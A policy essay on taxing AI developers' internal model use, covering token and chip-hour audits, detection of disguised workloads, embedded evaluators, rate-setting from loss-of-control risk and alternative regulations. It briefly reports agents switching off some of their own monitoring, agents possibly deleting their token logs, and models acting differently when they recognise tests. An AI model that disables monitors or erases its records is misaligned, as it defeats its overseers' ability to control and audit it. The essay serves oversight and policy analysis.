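The API logs give the number of tokens, and the permissions determine which tokens are taxed at a higher rate. The other records are mainly checks on these two. If the developer owns its data centre, other companies only have records of its chips and electricity, so an audit has to start with those records.

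Some developers probably keep most of these records already. Anthropic must have counted its internal use to value it at customer prices, and OpenAI's Control Room would almost certainly need a list of running jobs to stop research jobs.

Staff surveys would be a poor substitute for metering. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that a survey about model use in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and the questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. Employees would probably find it even harder to estimate how many tokens their agents used overnight.

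### An audit in three stages

Irwin and colleagues designed a staged audit for their token tax. The audit relies on the cloud company whose chips run the model, and the auditor moves to the next stage only if the previous one fails.

1. In a black-box audit, the cloud company compares the developer's reported tokens with its own logs, without seeing how the model works inside.
2. If that fails, the authority applies a norm rate, based on the average number of tokens that a model of the same type uses in one run.
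3. If the norm rate also fails, the developer must show outside auditors how the model generates its output, so that they can confirm the count. This is a white-box audit.

Irwin and colleagues call the first two stages "unsolved problems" and say that white-box audits would currently be necessary. A developer can divide the same text into tokens in several valid ways, secretly substitute a cheaper model for an expensive one, or use reasoning tokens that the auditor never sees. Irwin and colleagues suggest research into watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's text that might reveal which model wrote it and how many tokens it used. But an auditor needs the text to find a watermark, and the text that internal agents write normally stays inside the company.

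The norm rate is also harder to apply to internal use. An authority could estimate the average run of a popular released model from many companies' records, but only its developer uses an unreleased model. The developer's runs may range from a one-line answer to a week of research, so an average based on customers' use would be a poor estimate.

The audit is even weaker when the developer owns the data centre. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to the combined company, but a separate cloud company is useful because it keeps its own logs and does not owe the tax. In a combined company, the developer keeps the logs, checks them and reports the result, so a black-box audit only compares the developer's figures with each other. A white-box audit still works because it relies on outside auditors, not the cloud company.

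Irwin and colleagues also recommend an international register of advanced chips to help find companies that run open-source models privately. An auditor could also use the register to learn how many chips a frontier developer owns without relying on the developer's answer.

### What safety reports could supply

Researchers have proposed reports on internal models for safety reasons, and some of the contents would also help a tax authority. Charnock and colleagues divide the information they want into four categories:

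- **Capabilities** covers how internal models compare with public ones, their benchmark scores, and the share of internal inference that goes to models doing privileged tasks.
- **Usage** covers the models' tasks, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations** covers monitoring, attempts to defeat it, and the results of tests for misaligned behaviour.
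- **Governance** covers forbidden uses, who has access to the models, and how the company updates its rules.

The share of internal inference is the most useful item for a tax, because developers could report it in tokens or chip-hours. But a developer could truthfully report that privileged models did 80% of its internal inference without revealing whether that meant 40 billion tokens or 40 trillion. The figure would also be an average for the month before publication, so a developer that reported every three months could run fewer agents in the month being measured. The tasks and access lists would help an authority decide which tokens to tax at the higher rate. Benchmark scores would be of little use unless the tax depended on capability.

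The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's scheme, by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, covers AI systems that misbehave on their own initiative and employees who misuse them. For each danger, the developer reports on means, motive and opportunity, which are roughly what the model or person could do, would be inclined to do and would get the chance to do. The developer must update the report at least every three months, and within 14 days if a change undermines its argument that internal use is safe.

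Some of the evidence on means is close to what a tax return would have to report. It includes spending on inference for AI research, compared with researchers' salaries, and the computing used for experiments that AI models designed and coded. The evidence on opportunity includes the models' uses and permissions, and the number of people at each level of access. However, the scheme focuses on systems riskier than anything the developer has released, so it would leave out most office work done with released models.

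Both schemes depend on developers' own statements. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may find the reports hard to verify, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead. A tax would make those incentives much stronger, because a developer would save money on every token it didn't report.

### Reconciling the chip-hours

An auditor can check a developer's declared internal use by accounting for every chip. The chip-hours left after subtracting time spent serving customers, training models and sitting idle should equal the declared total.

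The invented developer from the earlier example uses 100,000 chips for customers, 100,000 for pretraining and 50,000 for internal work in a 720-hour month. In this example, it also has 10,000 chips that are idle or under repair, and it declares only two-thirds of its internal use.

| Item | Chip-hours (millions) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All installed chips (260,000) | 187.2 | Sellers' records and inspection |
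| Less idle chips and repairs | 7.2 | Scheduler logs and power readings |
| Less customer service | 72 | Invoices for 200 trillion tokens, and the model's speed |
| Less pretraining | 72 | Scheduler logs and saved versions of the model |
| Internal use that should remain | 36 | |
| Internal use that the developer declares | 24 | Internal API logs |
| Gap | 12 | |

A real developer would need more lines, for example for small training experiments and for the weight updates in reinforcement learning.

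The gap of 12 million chip-hours triggers a norm rate, which is an assumed number of tokens for the missing time. Irwin and colleagues would base their norm on tokens per run, but applying a norm of 2 million tokens per chip-hour requires knowing only the size of the gap. At that rate, the missing chip-hours count as 24 trillion tokens, although the developer processed about 16.7 trillion in that time.

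Whether hiding the work saves money depends on the rate for those 24 trillion tokens. Suppose the tax is 50 cents per million for ordinary use and $2.50 for privileged use, and the hidden work came from research agents that could change training code. The developer would have paid $41.7 million if it had declared the work. If the gap is taxed at the ordinary rate, it pays $12 million and saves nearly $30 million by hiding the work, but at the privileged rate it pays $60 million. The privileged rate should therefore apply to undeclared chip-hours unless the developer proves that the work was ordinary.

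The auditor estimates internal use by subtracting two larger figures, for customer service and pretraining, from the total, so small errors in those figures have a large effect on the estimate. If both are 5% too low, the estimate is 7.2 million chip-hours too high, which is a fifth of the true internal use. An authority would have to ignore small gaps to avoid charging honest developers for measurement errors. But if it ignored gaps below 2% of installed chip-hours, this developer could hide 3.7 million chip-hours a month, about a tenth of its internal use.

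A developer could hide internal use without leaving a gap in the totals by claiming that it spent 84 million chip-hours serving customers instead of 72 million. Its invoices would still show 200 trillion tokens, so the claim implies that each chip produced 2.38 million customer tokens an hour instead of 2.78 million. An auditor could check that rate by timing the released model on the same chips. The developer might reasonably reply that the rate is low because it keeps spare chips for busy periods, but it could also run research agents on those chips at night. High power readings when customers are buying few tokens would be a sign of this.

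A developer that reports the 12 million chip-hours as pretraining is harder to catch, because pretraining has no invoices to check them against. The auditor needs some way to tell what the chips were doing.

### Telling training from inference

Researchers have begun to test whether they can tell from a chip's electrical behaviour if the chip is training a model or running one. Their main aim is to help governments enforce limits on training.

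In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, to distinguish training from other work. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and their classifier was 98.2% accurate. They also tried 20 kinds of disguise. On the hardest cases, which the classifier had not seen before, accuracy was between 43% and 87%.

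Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead attached a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded five-second traces of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training was distinguishable mainly by a brief dip in power caused by the optimizer update, the step that changes the model's weights.

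Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways, testing each disguise on a detector trained only on the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, which hid small weight updates among long stretches of inference, it caught between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule that checked for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also made training 28% to 69% slower.

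A classifier may miss a disguise that its designers did not expect. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore recorded only permitted work (inference and idle time) and flagged anything that looked different. This method flagged at least 99.9% of hidden training. It also found all 188 periods of training that Kimpson inserted between inference jobs, with a median delay of three seconds.

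Kimpson's method can fail without warning if the operator tampers with the original recordings used to set the alarm threshold. Kimpson set the threshold using 340 five-second samples of permitted work. Adding 18 samples of training reduced detection of one disguise to zero, without causing any false alarms that might have revealed the problem. An inspector would therefore need to supervise the recordings closely.

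These results are less useful for a tax because the three studies address operators that disguise training as inference. If pretraining is untaxed, a developer gains by disguising inference as pretraining. The detectors are meant to classify a chip's work as training even if it is mostly inference with a little training, but a tax inspector would want to count the inference. A developer might therefore run research agents on a chip and add an occasional pointless weight update so that the whole job passes as training.

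None of the three studies set out to measure that disguise. The closest figure comes from Rahman and Tajdari, whose classifier mistook about 3% of non-training runs for training when nobody was trying to fool it. Kimpson's approach may be easier to adapt, because an inspector could record genuine pretraining and flag everything else, but someone would first have to test this reversed version.

These studies also did not address how to separate customers' inference from a developer's own. A customer's chatbot and a developer's agent that edits training code both run inference, so the auditor still needs invoices and API logs to tell them apart.

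Kimpson's monitor was also tested on a much smaller scale. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip running a small model. At the same rate, the invented developer's 250,000 working chips would cause about 28,000 false alarms an hour. Random checks would be more practical. If the developer reported its 12 million hidden chip-hours of inference as pretraining, one in seven of its reported pretraining hours would be inference. With perfectly accurate readings, 30 random checks of those hours would have a 99% chance of finding at least one false label, provided the developer didn't know in advance which chips and times the inspector would choose.

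Rahman and Tajdari note that an operator that owns its chips could falsify their readings, unlike a cloud customer, who doesn't control the host's hardware. Their method works against an owner only if the hardware prevents tampering. A separate probe avoids this problem, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect it to need physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters inside chips that would count clock cycles or another measure of computing. It also describes ways for an operator to prove facts about a job without revealing its code or data. A trustworthy meter could confirm the total chip-hours, but it wouldn't by itself show which were taxable.

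### Ways to avoid the tax

Each of the main ways to understate internal use leaves signs, but the signs can also have innocent explanations.

| Method | Effect on the tax | Sign to look for | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling work as pretraining | Lower | Pretraining hours rise, but the saved weights barely change | A failed training run |
| Moving work to a foreign affiliate | Lower, if the authority can't see the records | Domestic use falls, but agents contribute as much code as before | A new research office abroad |
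| Changing token counts | Lower | Fewer tokens per chip-hour on the same chips | A larger, slower model |
| Missing logs | Lower if missing use counts as zero; usually higher at the norm rate | A gap in chip-hours or in the numbering of log entries | A software fault |

An auditor who suspects relabelling can check most directly by looking at what the job produced. Pretraining changes a model's weights and does not normally write text or edit code. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* mentions an earlier proposal for "training transcripts", which are copies of the weights saved at different points in a training run. An auditor could examine these to see whether the model was learning. If a job wrote 10,000 changes to the company's code while the model's weights stayed the same, it would be hard to explain as pretraining.

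Auditors can't use the reconciliation to find work that a developer moves abroad unless the authority knows about the affiliate's chips. A law can make the developer liable for its affiliates' use, but auditors may have no right to enter a foreign data centre. They can look for evidence at home, such as transfers of model weights, payments to the affiliate, or foreign accounts with permission to change training code. If the developer can't provide the affiliate's logs, the authority could estimate the affiliate's use from the number of chips the affiliate bought.

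Changes to the tokenizer are easier to catch. Suppose the invented developer packs the same text into longer tokens, so that its count falls from 50 trillion to 40 trillion a month. This saves it $5 million a month in tax at the ordinary rate. But its output per chip-hour also falls, from 1.39 million tokens to 1.11 million over the same 36 million chip-hours, and a recount with a standard tokenizer would show that the amount of text had not changed.

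Logs may be missing even if the developer did not choose to omit them. In October 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had switched off some of their own monitoring, and an agent could also remove the record of its tokens. The norm rate should still apply in such cases, or developers would have a reason to be careless about logs. The auditor should also report the removal to the safety regulator, because an agent that removes its own records is a safety problem.

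### Trade secrets and embedded evaluators

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. Charnock and colleagues warn that figures on how a company divides its computing power could reveal a new pretraining run well before release and push competitors to speed up their own research. A list of agents' permissions could also show a thief which systems to attack, so Delaney and colleagues would put details of access controls in a confidential annex.

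In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company, and to give them access similar to its employees'. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise.

The companies and evaluators then disagreed about what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Companies feared that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, but those secrets can be relevant to a model's risks.

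Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, Accenture's specialist AI business Faculty, also raised doubts about independence. Anthropic agreed to fund the work. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

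The arrangement with METR is stronger. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees were working in its offices, with roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk staff. They can't see customer data, legally protected conversations with lawyers or, in general, the models' design. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can remove passages in narrow categories the two sides agreed on in advance. If METR thinks the company has removed too much, it can say so publicly.

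OpenAI has offered less. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their access depends on what each assessment needs, and may include source code, saved versions of models, training data and monitoring systems. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

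NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but concludes that the company has not kept Altman's promise. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

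The companies have not announced any task that involves counting internal use, and a six-week review of safety tests could not serve as an audit of a monthly tax. However, the agreements show that developers can let outsiders see very sensitive material under controlled conditions. A tax auditor would need chip-hours, token counts and permission lists, but would not usually need the customer data and model designs that Anthropic withholds from METR. The auditor could read the permission lists on site without taking copies.

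Some disputes over embedded evaluators would also matter less for tax auditors. Evaluators want to publish because the public needs their findings, but a tax auditor can report confidentially to the authority. The government, not the developer, would choose and pay the auditor. Kwon and Casper mention the US nuclear industry as a precedent for permanent access. Government inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data as it arrives.

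If a developer refuses access, the law could let the authority charge the norm rate on everything it can't verify. Suppose the invented developer shows only its customer invoices. The authority treats the other 115.2 million chip-hours as privileged internal use, equivalent to 230.4 trillion tokens, and bills the developer $576 million for the month. If the developer provided full records, it would owe $105 million for 40 trillion privileged tokens and 10 trillion ordinary ones. Refusing access would be worthwhile only if it valued its secrets at more than $471 million a month.

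## Setting the rate and weighing the alternatives

A corrective tax should equal the expected harm from one more unit of use. For loss of control, a designer can estimate that harm by multiplying the cost of a disaster by its probability and dividing by the number of tokens. Estimates of the probability differ so widely that the resulting tax could be a minor expense or high enough to effectively ban use.

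### From a disaster to a price per token

Suppose a loss of control would cost the world $10 trillion. The hypothetical developer in the earlier examples uses 50 trillion internal tokens a month, or 600 trillion a year. If that use has a 0.01% chance of causing a loss of control each year, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, or about $1.67 per million tokens.

| Yearly probability | Expected harm per year | Rate per million tokens | Rate compared with the $2 running cost |
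|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $100 million | $0.17 | 8% |
| 0.01% | $1 billion | $1.67 | 83% |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $16.67 | 8 times |
| 1% | $100 billion | $167 | 83 times |

OpenAI spent more than $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). The yearly tax would be about a twentieth of that spending at a probability of 0.01%, and more than five times that spending at 1%.

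People at the same company could defend very different rows of the table. Anthropic rates misalignment risk as "low", while its researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk works out to roughly 1% a year, though his estimate covers all AI, not just one developer's internal use.

Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of catastrophic risks "inherently speculative". They suggest that a government unsure of the harm can deliberately set a corrective tax too low, which limits the damage to useful activity and still raises money. But if the true probability were 1%, a rate of $1.67 would cover only a hundredth of the expected harm.

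The calculation also gives the average harm per token, but the tax should reflect the harm from one additional token. These are equal only if the probability rises in proportion to use. If it rises with the *n*th power of use, the harm from an additional token is *n* times the average. At a probability of 0.01%, the right rate is then $3.33 when *n* is 2 and 83 cents when *n* is 0.5. If most of the danger comes from running the model at all, *n* is close to zero, and each additional token adds little harm for a per-token tax to correct.

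One response is to let the rate change as evidence arrives. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, reach a similar conclusion about jobs, finding that any fixed AI tax does badly if policymakers are wrong about whether AI replaces workers or complements them. Their rule taxes automation when real wages fall and subsidises it when they rise. A risk tax has no equivalent measure to guide its rate. The closest is the number of reported incidents, but a rate that rose with that number would give developers a reason to report fewer.

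### Rates that vary with access, capability and safeguards

A tax can cover the same expected harm while charging more for riskier tokens. Of the hypothetical developer's 50 trillion monthly tokens, research agents that can change training code use 40 trillion, and office work uses the other 10 trillion. If the research agents' privileged tokens are each five times as risky as an ordinary token, raising $1 billion a year requires rates of about 40 cents per million ordinary tokens and $1.98 per million privileged tokens.

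The same method also works backwards, from a proposed rate to the probability of disaster it implies. The earlier examples used rates of 50 cents and $2.50, which would raise $1.26 billion a year from this developer. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, those rates imply a yearly probability of about 0.013%. A legislator who thinks the risk is ten times higher should want rates ten times higher.

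The privileged rate could also depend on capability. For example, it could double while a model is stronger than any the public can use. The higher rate should apply by default until outside evaluators have tested the model. It could end when any company releases a comparable model to the public.

Safeguards are harder to price. Suppose evaluators secretly instruct some agents to attempt forbidden actions and record how many attempts the developer's monitors catch. If the monitors catch 10 out of 10 attempts, the evaluators can be 95% confident only that the true catch rate is above 74%. They need 59 attempts without a miss to be equally confident that the rate is above 95%, and 299 for 99%.

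Developers also have to stop the attempts they catch, and OpenAI took more than two hours to do so in its September incident. The tests should therefore measure the time from the forbidden action to the end of the run.

If monitors really stopped 95% of dangerous actions before they did harm, the privileged rate should in theory fall from $1.98 to 10 cents. That cut would be too generous, because evaluators can plant only the kinds of failure they think of, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. A law could cap the reduction at half, which would still save the hypothetical developer about $475 million a year that could pay for a lot of monitoring.

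| Evidence | Effect on the rate |
|---|---|
| Auditors confirm that agents can't change training code or monitors | Ordinary rate, if the output doesn't train another model |
| Monitors catch enough planted attempts in unannounced tests, and staff stop the runs quickly | Reduction of up to half |
| Good scores on a published safety benchmark | Little or none |
| Few reported incidents, or a low risk rating by the developer | None |

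Faivre and Cen also consider tax exemptions for systems that do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that companies may pass the tests without reducing the underlying risk much. Planted attempts are harder to prepare for if evaluators keep changing them. A tax reduction should also lapse when the developer gives its agents new permissions or introduces a much stronger model.

### Tax reliefs for AI research

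US tax law already reduces the cost of research, so a risk tax could partly cancel out an existing relief. The simplest relief is that companies can normally deduct business taxes from their taxable profits. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, a $1 levy therefore costs a profitable company 79 cents.

This deduction doesn't by itself weaken the levy's incentive, because the government also takes 21% of what the research earns. Suppose a million tokens cost $2 to run, carry a $1.67 levy and produce research worth $3.50. The company would lose 17 cents before corporate tax and 13 cents after it, so either way it has a reason not to run them. A $1.67 levy that the company couldn't deduct would affect the decision as much as a deductible levy of $2.11.

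Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and pay no federal corporate income tax. A deduction saves them nothing until they have profits to set it against, whereas Google and Meta can use it immediately. The same levy would therefore take more cash from the loss-making developers in the short term.

Immediate expensing lets a company deduct research costs in the year it pays them. From 2022, companies had to spread these costs over several years, but Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025) reports that a new law restored immediate deduction for domestic research in tax years beginning after 2024. If the invented developer's $1.2 billion of yearly running costs all count as research, the deduction cuts a profitable company's tax by $252 million. The deduction mainly changes when the company pays tax, but it can become a subsidy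 if the company also deducts interest on borrowed money. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* describes the tax code as subsidising corporate borrowing for AI data centres.

The research credit is a more direct subsidy, because it reduces the tax bill itself. Under U.S. Code's *Credit for increasing research activities*, a company can count wages, supplies, and payments to others for the right to use computers. IRS's *Qualified research expenses* sets three conditions for computers:

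- Someone other than the taxpayer must own and operate the computer.
- It must be away from the taxpayer's premises.
- The taxpayer must not be its "primary user".

A developer that owns its data centre gets no credit for the use of its chips, though it might get some for electricity. The rules treat ordinary power bills as overhead but allow claims for extraordinary electricity use that the research itself requires, such as for laser or nuclear research. A developer could argue that running AI chips is similar.

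The problem for a developer that rents is that it may reserve whole clusters for itself and so become their primary user. The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* explains that the Treasury wrote the conditions in 1989 with shared mainframes in mind and has not revised them. The rules don't define "computer" or "primary user". Even if "primary user" means whoever accounts for more than half of a computer's use, a cloud customer may not know who else used the same server.

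Under these rules, an engineer's wages for qualifying research count towards the credit, but if an AI agent does the same work on the developer's own chips, at most the electricity counts. The credit therefore gives developers a small reason to prefer human researchers.

OpenAI asked the Treasury in June 2026 to modernise the computer rule. The law professor Andrew Leahey supports the request in *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026), arguing that reserving capacity in someone else's data centre is not the same as owning it. He suggests presuming that a customer is buying a service if the provider owns, operates and maintains the equipment off the customer's premises and bears the costs and risks of ownership. The Treasury could still reject arrangements in which the customer was the real owner.

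The change would make internal agents cheaper for developers that rent computing power. If the credit were worth 10% of the cost of computing (the true figure depends on a company's past spending), it would save 20 cents per million tokens when a million tokens cost $2. That would offset 12% of a $1.67 levy but more than cancel a 17-cent levy.

An existing exclusion does little to prevent this. According to IRS (2016), the credit generally excludes software that a company develops mainly for its own internal use, but the law makes an exception for software used in qualifying research. The exclusion is therefore more likely to affect a model that runs payroll than one that runs AI experiments.

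OpenAI has also asked for a larger tax relief. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reports that the company wanted the government to extend a 35% credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres, server makers and parts of the electricity grid. If data centre investment made up half of the $2 running cost per million tokens, the credit would be worth about 35 cents.

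Congress could avoid subsidising and taxing the same use by denying the research credit for computing that is taxable at the privileged rate. It would also need to exclude the levy itself from the credit. Otherwise, if a cloud company passed the levy on in its rent, the customer might claim the credit on that amount.

### What tax experts recommend

Faivre and Cen support AI taxes aimed at specific harms, alongside other rules. For the catastrophic risks of large models, they suggest taxes on windfall or excess profits, but acknowledge that these taxes don't put a price on particular harms. An unprofitable laboratory would owe nothing under such a tax, whatever its models did inside the company.

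They do recognise that a tax on API use could encourage companies to develop AI internally, and suggest adding a data centre tax to prevent this. But they raise the problem when discussing companies that replace workers, and don't return to it when discussing loss of control.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), two economists writing for Brookings, a think tank, provide some support for a corrective tax. They include taxing harm to others among the principles of good tax policy, and they list existential risks among the possible harms from AI development. However, Korinek argues in *Future tax policy* that AI taxes should distinguish final services from productive investment. A developer's research agents look like productive investment, which would normally be a reason not to tax them. The distinction doesn't settle what to do when the investment is itself dangerous. Korinek is an unpaid member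 of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the company had no input into the article.

Gordon and Patel, at the Tax Policy Center, would rather improve the taxation of capital income than create a special AI tax. They object that a compute tax discourages the training that improves models, and that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike. Their main concerns are jobs and the national debt, and they don't discuss internal use. Their argument is therefore stronger against an AI tax meant to raise revenue than against one meant to reduce a particular risk.

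### When a limit works better than a price

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes with limits when a government doesn't know exactly how much an activity is worth to companies. A tax sets the price of the activity, but the government can't be sure how much of it companies will do, whereas under a limit the amount is fixed and the cost of complying is uncertain.

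Suppose a government wants internal use to be 50 trillion tokens a month. It can cap use at that level or set a tax that it expects to have the same result. Research then turns out to be worth $1 more per million tokens than the government expected. If the value of further use falls by 10 cents per million tokens with each extra trillion, a developer under the tax expands to 60 trillion tokens a month, while one under the cap stays at 50 trillion.

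Which result is better depends on how quickly the harm from each additional token rises. In the table, the loss is the value society gives up each month compared with the best level of use.

| Rise in harm per million tokens with each extra trillion | Best level of use | Loss under the tax | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 58.3 trillion | $0.2 million | $4.2 million |
| 50 cents | 51.7 trillion | $20.8 million | $0.8 million |

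In general, let *v* be how fast the value of further use falls and *h* how fast its harm rises. If *σ*² is the variance of the government's error about the value, the tax's average advantage over the cap is

*σ*²(*v* − *h*)/(2*v*²).

The tax is better when *v* is larger than *h*, and the cap is better when *h* is larger. Uncertainty about the probability of disaster doesn't favour either one in this simple model, because a government that used the wrong probability would aim for the same wrong amount of use with either.

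For tokens alone, the case for a cap is weaker than it may appear. If every token has the same tiny chance of causing a disaster, the next trillion tokens add no more expected harm than the previous trillion, however enormous the disaster would be. This favours a tax.

Harm is more likely to rise steeply at particular thresholds. One agent with permission to switch off every monitor may be far more dangerous than a thousand agents without that permission. Risk could also jump when a developer runs more agents than its staff and monitors can supervise. Limits are therefore better than a tax for controlling permissions and the number of agents, while a tax can discourage unnecessary use within those limits.

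### Licences, caps, insurance and computing taxes

Four alternatives could replace a tax on internal use or work alongside it.

| Instrument | Where it works best | Main weakness for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Decisions to give a model dangerous permissions | The government needs experts who can judge the model |
| Cap on internal use | Volumes above which risk rises sharply | Developers may use stronger models for each permitted token |
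| Liability with compulsory insurance | Smaller incidents with identifiable victims | No company can pay for a global disaster |
| Tax on all computing | Cases in which nobody can separate internal from external use | Most of the tax falls on other work |

A government could require a developer to get a licence before letting an unreleased model change training code or security systems. The government would not need to put a price on catastrophe, but someone would still have to decide what is safe enough. A licence also gives a developer little reason to improve safety beyond its conditions or to use the model less.

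A tax could help pay for the experts. Faivre and Cen report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre, received up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. A $1 billion tax would raise 100 times as much, although Congress would have to reserve the money for experts.

A cap on internal use requires the same measurement of usage as a tax and creates similar reasons to cheat. If developers could trade their allowances, those with the most valuable research would buy the most. Trading would keep the cap's cost down, but it could concentrate internal use at the developer with the most capable model. Separate limits for each developer would prevent this concentration.

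Liability makes the developer pay for harm after it happens, so the government doesn't have to estimate the probability in advance. But a company can't pay more than it owns. A developer with $500 billion in assets would pay at most 5% of a $10 trillion loss. If that loss has a 0.01% chance of happening each year, the developer's expected payment is $50 million a year, or about 8 cents per million tokens, while the expected harm is $1 billion a year.

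Compulsory insurance of $100 billion would raise the available funds to 6% of the loss. It might help more by giving insurers a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards before setting a premium. Insurers could learn from claims after break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but they would have no record of disasters to help them price the largest risk.

**A tax on all computing.** National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* describes a compute tax as falling on the model provider. Such a tax would cover internal use, but it is poorly targeted. To charge the invented developer $1.67 per million internal tokens, the rate would have to be about $2.31 per chip-hour. If the tax also covered serving customers and pretraining, the developer would owe $417 million a month, only a fifth of it for internal use. Tokens sold to customers at $3 per million would be taxed at 83 cents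 per million.

Combining a licence for dangerous permissions with a tax on the remaining internal use would fit the risk better than any of the four policies alone. The licence would cover decisions where one mistake could be catastrophic, and the tax would give the developer a continuing reason to reduce risk. Liability would still be useful for ordinary damage, and a computing tax could be a fallback if token records proved unreliable.

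### Objections and replies

**A levy may barely reduce valuable research.** When chips are scarce, the real cost of internal use is the sales the developer gives up. In the running example, each million internal tokens uses computing that could have earned $6 from customers, so a levy of $1.67 raises the cost by 28%. If a 10% rise in cost reduces use by 1%, internal use falls by less than 3%.

A developer may still change how it does the research, for example by removing unnecessary permissions to qualify for the ordinary rate. A corrective tax is meant to let research continue if it is worth more than its cost and expected harm. But if the government has greatly underestimated the harm, the tax may be too low to deter research that isn't worth the risk, which is another reason for firm limits on the most dangerous permissions.

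**A levy may slow safety work.** Exemptions for contained tests and monitors would help, but much safety research would still be taxable. If that research made up 10% of the developer's internal use, the developer would pay $100 million a year in tax on it at $1.67 per million tokens. The government could return that money as grants for safety research, with outside experts choosing the projects. Grants would be slower than an exemption, but a developer couldn't automatically reduce its tax by relabelling a commercial project as safety work.

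**Developers may move abroad.** *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (Ostertag, 2026) argues that a compute tax would drive investment overseas and slow productivity growth. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* warns that it could weaken American competitiveness. A tax only on internal use would cover less computing, but developers may find it easier to move research agents abroad than services that need to be near customers.

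US law already makes foreign research more expensive. Under the U.S. Code's *Amortization of research and experimental expenditures*, a company must spread the deduction for foreign research over 15 years. At a 6% interest rate, this delay costs a profitable company about as much as a levy of 18 cents per million tokens on computing that costs $2. The delay could deter a company from moving research abroad to avoid a 17-cent levy, but not a $1.67 levy. With a higher levy, the government would need agreements with other countries or a charge on models that agents abroad helped to build.

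Faivre and Cen warn that companies may treat a tax as a "moral license" to continue the harmful practice. They are especially worried about irreversible harm, and give unsafe AI development as an example. An executive who has paid $100 million for privileged use may find it easier to dismiss an employee's safety concerns.

The law can at least make clear that paying the tax does not exempt a developer from other rules. Payment should not count as a defence in court or as evidence that a model is safe. If a developer gives a model a forbidden permission, regulators should be able to stop the run even when the developer has declared every token and paid the tax on it.
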